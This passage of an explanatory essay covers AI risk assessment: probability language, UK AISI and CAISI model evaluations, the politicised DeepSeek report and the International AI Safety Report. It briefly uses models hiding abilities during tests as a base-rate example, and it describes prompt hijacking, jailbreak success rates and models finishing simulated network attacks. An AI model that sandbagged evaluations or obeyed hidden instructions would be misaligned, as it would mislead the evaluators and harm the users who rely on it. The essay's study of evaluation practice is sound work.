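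*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) looked more closely at how the 50 analysts in this experiment had worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed. They were also less likely to use base rates, which are how common each possibility was initially. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found no reduction in confirmation bias.

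Ignoring base rates can mislead an analyst. Suppose 5% of AI models hide their abilities during tests, and a detector flags 80% of those models and 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged model is hiding its abilities is only about 30%, because models that don't hide them are so much more common. In an ACH table, the flag would count against the hypothesis that the model isn't hiding anything, and the analyst might conclude that it probably is. The table also has no natural place to record that two pieces of evidence came from the same source.

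A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and newly trained analysts may use the method worse than experienced ones. Still, an AI company that says its assessors used a structured technique has given little evidence that their conclusions are sound. Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. An AI company could easily do the same with several assessors' private estimates. The gain would be smaller if the assessors all made the same mistake, which the company would have difficulty detecting without a known answer.

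### What readers think "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, assigns probabilities to certain phrases, such as "very likely" for more than 90%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised a test of whether the public understands these phrases. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries, answering in 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw only the phrases but could consult the table of definitions. The other also saw the range in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

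In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. Adding the numerical range improved understanding in all the languages, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of answers that matched the definitions. Budescu also reported that researchers had tried changing the definitions instead. They set new ranges for four phrases based on how Americans ordinarily understood them, then checked those ranges against the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

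Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether writers could drop probability words and give only numbers. In the study, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast said "likely", "60% to 90%" or both, or the equivalents for "unlikely", using NATO's definitions. Participants then gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of what the analyst meant.

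Mandel and Irwin measured agreement in three ways: whether a participant's best estimate fell inside NATO's range, how far it was from the middle of that range, and what share of the participant's own range overlapped with NATO's. Someone who thought "likely" meant 50% to 70%, for instance, would score 50% on overlap. On all three measures, participants who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed more closely with NATO than those who saw only words. Adding words to the numbers did not improve agreement further. Participants who saw only words also answered "50%" more often, which people sometimes choose to mean that they have no idea.

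Writers may still prefer words to numbers, sometimes because words let them exaggerate without lying. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) describes two experiments, one of them with academic researchers reporting results to government policymakers, in which people strategically chose words over precise numbers when they wanted to persuade. Someone who knows that a probability is 57% but wants it to sound higher would have to lie to write "66%", but can write "probable" without lying.

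Describing a probability in words can also turn an assessment into policy advice. Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than a recommendation. A 20% risk could be described as "there is some chance that the safeguards will fail", which sounds like a reason to wait, or as "the safeguards are unlikely to fail", which sounds like permission to release.

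These findings probably apply to AI more directly than those on auditors, because testing whether a reader understood the assessor's estimate doesn't require knowing the true risk. A company could ask its directors what they think "unlikely" means before they read the risk report. However, the participants were members of the public, and directors and ministers can ask the author what a word means. The JIC's probability yardstick would help them only if they saw the percentages beside the words.

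Standard ranges are also too wide for the most serious AI risks. On NATO's scale, "highly unlikely" covers everything below 10%. If an accident would kill a million people, a 5% chance of it means 50,000 expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 100. Budescu recommends that authors give a narrower range when their evidence supports one. For a rare catastrophe it often doesn't, and an assessor who writes "0.01%" anyway may be badly wrong, even though readers will understand the figure clearly.

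## Government evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Both are publicly funded, so neither depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests. But each belongs to a government department with its own goals for AI. Those goals visibly affected how CAISI's findings reached the public when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025.

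### What the UK institute can ask for

UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes Britain's technology industry. The institute is not a regulator and cannot compel access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer, so it tests unreleased models only when companies agree.

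UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute wants from AI developers. It asks for the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and give the model extra training. Without this access, testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is capable of fulfilling it. The institute also wants regular discussions with the developer's engineers and the results of the developer's own tests.

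The time available before a model's release limits what UK AISI can learn. It planned three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If they reveal something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks examining the model by hand. The most thorough tests take several weeks and can include trials of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. An evaluator with 10 to 14 days' notice, which is what outside groups often get, could finish only the lighter tests before release. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the two models were similar enough.

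To save time, the institute's staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft much of the report before they receive the model. The draft includes the kinds of headline claims they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers can criticise it while there is still time to change the tests. Although staff set the scoring rules before they see any results, they still adjust their prompts and tools once they have the model. A report drafted in advance may also lack a section for behaviour that nobody expected.

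### What developers, ministers and the public receive

The developer gets the results first. UK AISI aims to report to the developer before a model is released, while there is still time to strengthen its safeguards. The institute also treats the work as commercially sensitive. Staff see only the information their role requires, and they use code names for each developer and each round of testing.

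The institute keeps some information from the developer too. It wants guarantees that companies will not record its tests, because a company that had the questions could train its next model to pass them. It was also still deciding how to tell developers about findings that affect national security. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to challenge a finding or act on it. Engineers who know only that an attack succeeded may be unable to tell whether the evaluator made a mistake, or to fix the weakness the attack exploited.

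In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they had fixed weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI had found in their systems. But the companies chose which examples to describe, and outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they rejected or put off. A public log giving only the number of serious findings, and how many the developer fixed before release, would show a good deal about the institutes' influence without revealing much about the attacks.

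Even less is public about advice to ministers, which British governments do not normally publish. The UK AI Security Institute's stated mission is to give governments evidence about the safety of advanced AI, but an outsider can't tell whether a minister received a confidence level with a finding, or whether an official softened the wording first.

The public sees only selected reports. These reports don't certify that a model is safe, because UK AISI considers the science of evaluation too immature for that. So when a company says the institute tested its model before release, that doesn't mean the institute approved it.

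### How UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. A developer can benefit when its model sounds dangerous, because that also makes the model sound capable. An evaluator with nothing to sell is therefore useful for checking alarming claims as well as reassuring ones.

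UK AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

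From this UK AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". It added that the attacker would need to have network access already, and noted elsewhere that its staff had explicitly directed the model to attack. The test therefore doesn't show that the model would attack anyone on its own initiative, or that it could break into a well-defended target such as a bank.

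The test's limits could make the model look either more or less capable than it is. The simulated network had no staff defending it, lacked common security tools, and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. A real network would usually be harder to attack, and UK AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. But the institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The model was still improving as it approached the cap, so it would probably have scored higher with more computing power. The words "at least" refer to this second limit.

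UK AISI was equally careful in interpreting Mythos Preview's failure to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported months later that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so the first result did not show a lasting inability.

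The report omits information that a decision-maker would want. It gives no confidence interval for the 3 successes in 10 attempts, although so few attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts, not only the three that succeeded. UK AISI also didn't state how long it had the model, which safeguards were on, or whether Anthropic could ask for changes to the text, so readers can't judge how independent the evaluation was in its access to the model or its control of publication.

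The institute puts its policy advice at the end, under its own heading. It tells organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and refers them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It does not advise Anthropic on whether to release the model or ministers on whether to regulate it. Separating advice from findings is easier here than it was in the Iraq dossier, partly because security updates are uncontroversial. The caveats also reached at least some readers. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports the 3-in-10 result with a warning that the number gives only a partial picture.

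### CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. Like its British counterpart, it cannot block a model's release. Commerce is responsible for promoting American business, and NIST's press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, discussed below, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

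CAISI's access to American models depends on agreements. In August 2024, under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered testing before and after release. More recent work shows that companies still give it special access. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with non-public versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some of their safeguards switched off.

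CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST. This could give CAISI's findings more practical effect than a published report, because an agency can decline to buy a model without any new law.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model on their own computers. CAISI can therefore test these models without the developer's agreement, and the developer can't shorten the testing or withdraw access.

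### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, CAISI released a technical report comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek with leading American models. The table gives the results NIST chose for its press release.

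| Subject | Main result | What the press release left out or played down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1. | The gap was much smaller on some other tests. |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. | The heading refers to American models in the plural. |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions than those using leading American models. | The underlying rates. |
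| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. | Users can remove the safeguards of a downloaded model anyway. |
| Politics | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. | The underlying rates. |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. | This fits poorly with the headline that DeepSeek lags in adoption. |

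In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to help. Both matter to a business building a product on one of these models. The jailbreaking gap is too large to be explained by chance or a small difference in method.

Ratios are less informative without the rates behind them. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%. The technical report's rates for repeating political narratives, as given in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, were 5% and 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models. Even at the higher rate, most of DeepSeek's answers did not repeat the narratives, but a reader of the press release could easily assume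 the rates were worse.

### From the technical report to the Secretary's statement

The press release compares the best DeepSeek model with whichever American model did best. On that comparison the American side won almost every benchmark. In December 2025, CAISI printed a fuller table of scores beside those of a newer Chinese model, and it gives a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
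|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 86.2% |

V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 at hacking but almost level with it on general knowledge, and it beat Opus 4 at mathematics. It also outscored gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks in the full table, although gpt-oss is much smaller. A company choosing between open-weight models in September 2025 might have cared more about the comparison with gpt-oss than the one with GPT-5.

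NIST quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the second paragraph of the press release, before giving any numbers. He credits President Trump's plan, says "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In a social media post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he added that letting adversaries control AI poses serious risks to American security.

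The first claim exaggerates a real finding. The second goes beyond the evaluation, because CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, a Chinese one, and its results could not show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous. A Commerce Secretary is entitled to give policy advice, but Lutnick gave his in the announcement of the findings, as though it followed from them.

News reports spread the broader version. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, began its article by saying the report revealed that the United States was outperforming China. Axios quoted Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The evaluation is relevant to that bill because a hijacked agent on an official's computer could leak passwords. But the case for a ban also depends on things CAISI's benchmarks don't measure,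 such as what happens to data that officials send to DeepSeek's own app.

In a June 2026 letter about CAISI, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the press release as his source for the DeepSeek evaluation. He copied the letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, among others. An official who followed his reference would read Lutnick's interpretation before any benchmark result.

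### The critics and the case for the evaluation

The angriest published criticism was Eric Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford says in the essay that he develops AI models with their refusals removed, so he had both practical knowledge of open models and an interest in defending them.

His main complaint is that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere. He correctly points out that CAISI reported no backdoors, spyware or data theft, which is a fair warning to anyone who took the report as evidence of spying. But the press release contains no claim that CAISI found any of these. Its security results concern hijacking and jailbreaking, which can also affect a model running on a private computer.

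Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. This is a real drawback, but evaluators usually keep benchmarks private because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. As a compromise, CAISI could let a second evaluator, perhaps one outside the United States, run the private tests under a confidentiality agreement.

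Two of his other objections are weaker. He says CAISI made no comparison with other open models, but it did include gpt-oss, which is open. It left out Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. He also describes the cost finding as a claim about the price per token, but NIST was comparing the cost of reaching similar performance. A model with half the price per token still costs more to use if it needs three times as many tokens.

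The jailbreaking results are just as useful to a buyer if he is right that they reflect DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. A more important limit, which CAISI has since acknowledged in its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, is that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. The 94% figure therefore matters most to a business whose customers might misuse its chatbot, and much less to anyone worried about a skilled attacker who has downloaded the model.

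Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek had only just released. Almost any careful evaluation of a fast-moving company will have this problem. The omission would have mattered less if Lutnick had described the results as a snapshot.

The best argument for the evaluation is that developers' own figures are unreliable. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, urges caution about self-reported scores and cites CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently under independent tests. It also reproduces a chart from CAISI's technical report, which shows that new models built on Chinese open-weight models had come to outnumber those built on American ones. The study's tone is very different from Lutnick's, so its use of the data suggests that CAISI's report was more than propaganda.

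Meinhardt and colleagues also show that the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the measure. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, the best Chinese models were in a statistical tie with the leading American ones in December 2025. Users may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and developers can tune their models to win votes, so the tie doesn't refute CAISI's finding. But it does mean that Chinese models were "trailing far behind" only on some tasks, such as hacking, and not on everything people use AI for.

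### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published four more evaluations of Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with UK AISI. None includes a statement from a politician. All four describe the Chinese model as behind the best American ones, but all also contain results that are harder to reconcile with a message of American dominance.

| Model and date | Main conclusion | Other results |
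|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models | Heavily censored in Chinese, relatively uncensored in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier | No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it |
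| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking | Completed the 32-step network attack once in 10 attempts |

The V4 Pro report is the most useful for comparison because it concerns the same company. CAISI (2026) says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This matters because the choice of benchmarks largely determined the conclusion. On DeepSeek's own selection, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, while on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

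To calculate the gap, CAISI estimated each model's general ability from the tasks it solved and how hard they were. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

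The gap between the models varied widely across the tests in that average. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private software benchmark, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The private result may be more trustworthy because DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions, but CAISI designed the test and nobody outside CAISI can inspect it. Readers who distrust CAISI will give that result less weight and estimate a smaller gap.

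CAISI's finding on DeepSeek's prices is the clearest sign that its staff could publish an unwelcome result. In September 2025, the Commerce Department announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Seven months later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability. Compared with GPT-5.4 mini, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

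The GLM-5.2 report has a better layout than its predecessors. For each topic, CAISI puts its overall assessment, its own test results and the developer's claims in separate rows, so readers can distinguish its judgements from the evidence. Z.ai, the model's developer, had claimed an ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software benchmark. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which suggests it was not seeking the worst possible result, since the model's scores would have been 5% to 10% lower without it. However, several of the assessments use the word "probably" without giving a percentage.

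The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's release and before the July 27 deadline Moonshot had set for making the weights downloadable. This gave defenders a few days' warning before attackers could run their own copies.

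The conclusion about K3's one success is worded much like the one in the Mythos Preview report, with the same warnings that the network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes added that the network was deliberately built with a route for the attack. One success in 10 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the result alone could not show that K3 was worse than Mythos Preview had been in April. The step counts again give a clearer comparison, with K3 reaching step 17 on average and the best American models reaching 28.5. The institutes also warned that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

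### Independence from a government

CAISI was almost completely independent of the developer in its DeepSeek evaluation. It took no money from DeepSeek and didn't need the company's permission for access or publication. The pressure came from CAISI's own department, which wanted customers to choose American AI and whose senior official used the results to tell them to do so. Private evaluators who depend on developers for access face pressure from those developers instead.

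A government can influence an evaluation by choosing which country's models to examine and which faults to look for, even if it never alters a score. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Hartford complains that it ran no matching test for American bias. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 include no political test, which makes them easier to see as technical work.

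UK AISI points out that state bodies can also use national security information to judge which risks are serious, and private evaluators can't match this. An intelligence agency may know, for example, whether a criminal group is already trying to use AI for a particular kind of attack. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an assessment that relies on secret evidence, and a government that publishes it may leave out the doubts. Both problems arose with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

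The UK institute has more reason to worry about how companies react. Like METR, it could lose access to future models after a harsh report, and the British government also wants AI firms to invest in the country. Nothing in its Mythos Preview report looks softened, and the result did not suggest that the risk was small. But Anthropic had already described the model as dangerous, so the report doesn't show whether UK AISI would contradict a developer.

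For CAISI, a comparable test would be a report that an American model is unsafe for work the administration wants the model to do. CAISI's role in federal procurement makes such a conflict possible. In the meantime, the Commerce Department could adopt the rule that Britain's government accepted after the invasion of Iraq, and publish its own case separately from CAISI's assessments. Lutnick could have said everything he said about DeepSeek in his own statement a day later, with a link to the report.

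## The International AI Safety Report: assessment without policy recommendations

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report assesses evidence that others have published and makes no policy recommendations. UK AISI does give some advice, but keeps it separate from its findings.

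The first edition came out in January 2025. AI changes too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so two short "Key Updates" followed that year. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November one covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026. It used evidence published before December 2025, so it was already missing important results by April, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview.

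### Who writes it and who has the last word

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The table shows who else worked on the 2026 edition.

| Group | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Writing team | Over 30 people, including the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads | Decide the content |
| Subject specialists | Outside researchers | Comment on early drafts |
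| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Give technical feedback on the full draft |
| Senior advisers | 24 leading researchers | Comment on the full draft |
| Companies and civil society | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, RAND, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others | Comment on the full draft |
| Secretariat | Staff of UK AISI and of Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works | Supports the chair and writers |

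The writers consider reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate", and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the result. Neither China nor OpenAI could therefore veto a sentence, but a reviewer who noticed a real mistake couldn't insist on a correction either. Bengio and colleagues describe no way to contest a rejected comment. By the bank supervisors' standard for effective challenge, the reviewers have plenty of competence but no guaranteed influence.

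This arrangement does make it easy to report disagreement. Bengio's contributors don't have to agree with one another, whereas in 2002 every member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had to accept the text of an assessment. Some contributors clearly disagree, since the senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Nemeth's experiments give reason to value sincere critics like these.

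### Which governments backed it

The 29 nations that nominated a panel member include Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not nominate one. Thirty nations nominated a member for the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

A government that nominates a panel member gives the report only weak support. In its launch press release, the International AI Safety Report team describes the report as "backed by" the panel, but the report lists the panel as having given "technical feedback only". The report also carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. A minister could therefore reject a conclusion without contradicting anything the government had signed.

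The British government is more closely involved in the report than any other government. It commissioned the report, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. It also holds the copyright and employs part of the secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content, so Britain could influence it only through money and staff.

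Two politicians give their opinions in the forewords. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, calls fair access to data and computing power essential, which is a policy position. His foreword is signed and separate from the assessment, so readers are unlikely to mistake his opinion for a finding, a mistake they could make with Howard Lutnick's comments in the DeepSeek press release.

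### How the writers describe evidence and disagreement

The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report separates its forecast about jobs from economists' disagreements and the early evidence. The report predicts that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Economists disagree about the consequences. Some expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The report doesn't suggest retraining workers or taxing AI companies. It also doesn't put a percentage on "likely". Nor does it indicate how many economists hold each view, so a minister can't tell whether they are evenly split or a few disagree with a large majority.

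The International AI Safety Report says that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. It says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. One government might see this as a reason to restrict the models, and another as a reason to give them to its own security staff. The 77% figure would be more useful alongside details such as how long the agent had and how many false alarms it raised.

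The International AI Safety Report is least informative on progress up to 2030. It says progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, which would fit almost any outcome. That may be an honest description of what experts know, but a minister planning a budget needs some idea of which path is most likely. For this edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, which give readers something more definite to plan around.

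Readers can still find advice where the writers intended none. Bengio and colleagues write that several safeguards used together make AI systems more robust. This claim leaves open whether the extra protection is worthwhile, but IISD reported it as a recommendation and put "Recommends Solutions" in its headline. Collins and Mandel found that probability words carry implied advice, which suggests that careful wording can reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

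### Why assessors should leave out policy

The best-known discussion of this question is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The council is the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Congress ordered the study after bitter disputes over how federal agencies regulated saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Some critics wanted to take scientific assessment away from the regulators.

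The committee distinguished between risk assessment, which estimates how a substance affects people's health, and risk management, which weighs the options and chooses one. It worried about gaps in the evidence. For example, an assessor may know how many rats developed cancer at a high dose but have to estimate what happens at a much lower one. Scientifically respectable methods may give very different estimates. Three standard mathematical models, applied to the same data on one chemical, put the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. An agency aiming for that level of risk would set a limit 90 times stricter with the first model than with the third.

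An official who wants to ban the chemical can therefore choose the first model, and one who doesn't can choose the third. Both can defend the choice without falsifying anything. The committee warned that agencies might do this across a whole assessment, making cautious assumptions about substances they wanted to regulate and relaxed ones about the rest. It added that mere suspicion of this can discredit an assessment and the decision based on it.

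AI evaluators have the same freedom. In the invented hacking case, a manager who wants to release the model will quote the 30% success rate, and an official who wants a delay will quote the top of the interval, 65%, which exceeds the company's threshold.

The committee had little direct evidence that this kind of bias was common. It relied mostly on its members' experience, and its survey of agencies found no clear link between policy influence on assessments and how closely assessors worked with policymakers. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that assessors lean towards a convenient answer, although those auditors were protecting their fees rather than a policy they believed in.

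For this reason the National Research Council committee recommended separating the two kinds of reasoning but not the people. It opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation, which it expected to cause delays and stop assessors and regulators from talking to each other. It wanted agencies to do the following instead:

- publish a written assessment before deciding, which distinguishes the scientific grounds for each conclusion from the policy grounds
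- adopt common guidelines that settle in advance which assumptions to use when the evidence is incomplete
- have independent scientists review the assessment before the agency announces what it intends to do, since by then it has effectively decided
- let those scientists review decisions not to regulate as well

The last point matters for AI, because a developer's most consequential conclusion is often that a model needs no further safeguards.

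The report's writers can have policy preferences even though it makes no recommendations. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee never gives a view on policy, under the committee's "golden rule", but Bengio is free to campaign outside the report. By the committee's reasoning, his views could influence which studies the report emphasises. The reviewers who disagree with him are the main protection against this, so their lack of guaranteed influence is a more serious problem.

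### Values inside the assessment

Philosophers have argued that nobody can fully separate assessment from values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

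Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause a large fraud, which $1 million of extra safeguards would certainly prevent. The safeguards are worth buying if the fraud would cost $50 million, because the chance only has to be above 2%, but not if it would cost $5 million, because the chance would have to be above 20%. An assessor who can write only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" has to judge how much the harm matters, which is the decision-maker's job.

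The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 10% and let the official decide what to do. Rudner had expected this answer, and argued that a scientist who reports 10% has still decided that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. He was right, but this remaining judgement does less damage if the assessor gives a range and shows which assumptions change it, as with the three cancer models. A minister can then see how cautious each assumption is.

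Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values also enter earlier, before anyone has a probability to report. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Someone more worried about missing a cancer than about raising a false alarm has a reason to count the doubtful slides as cancer. The National Research Council committee had made a similar point about benign tumours in 1983, and thought a scientist might not notice making a value judgement.

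In a 2009 book, Douglas argued that values can properly affect how much evidence an assessor demands, but can't take the place of evidence. For example, an evaluator may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe because an accident would kill many people, but may not conclude that the model is unsafe because a ban would be good for society. This distinction answers most of the objection. Accepting it means giving up the claim that an assessment can be free of values, but assessors must still not slant their findings towards a preferred policy.

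The choice of which risks to study is harder to defend as neutral. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that they consulted widely, that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's panel covers broader concerns. These reasons are sensible, and readers can see them and disagree. But even if the report treats each topic fairly, a government whose citizens worry mainly about surveillance will get less from it than one worried about biological weapons.

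The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" about how much evidence governments need before they act. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. The report leaves governments to make the value judgement about which mistake is worse.

### When assessors answer the wrong question

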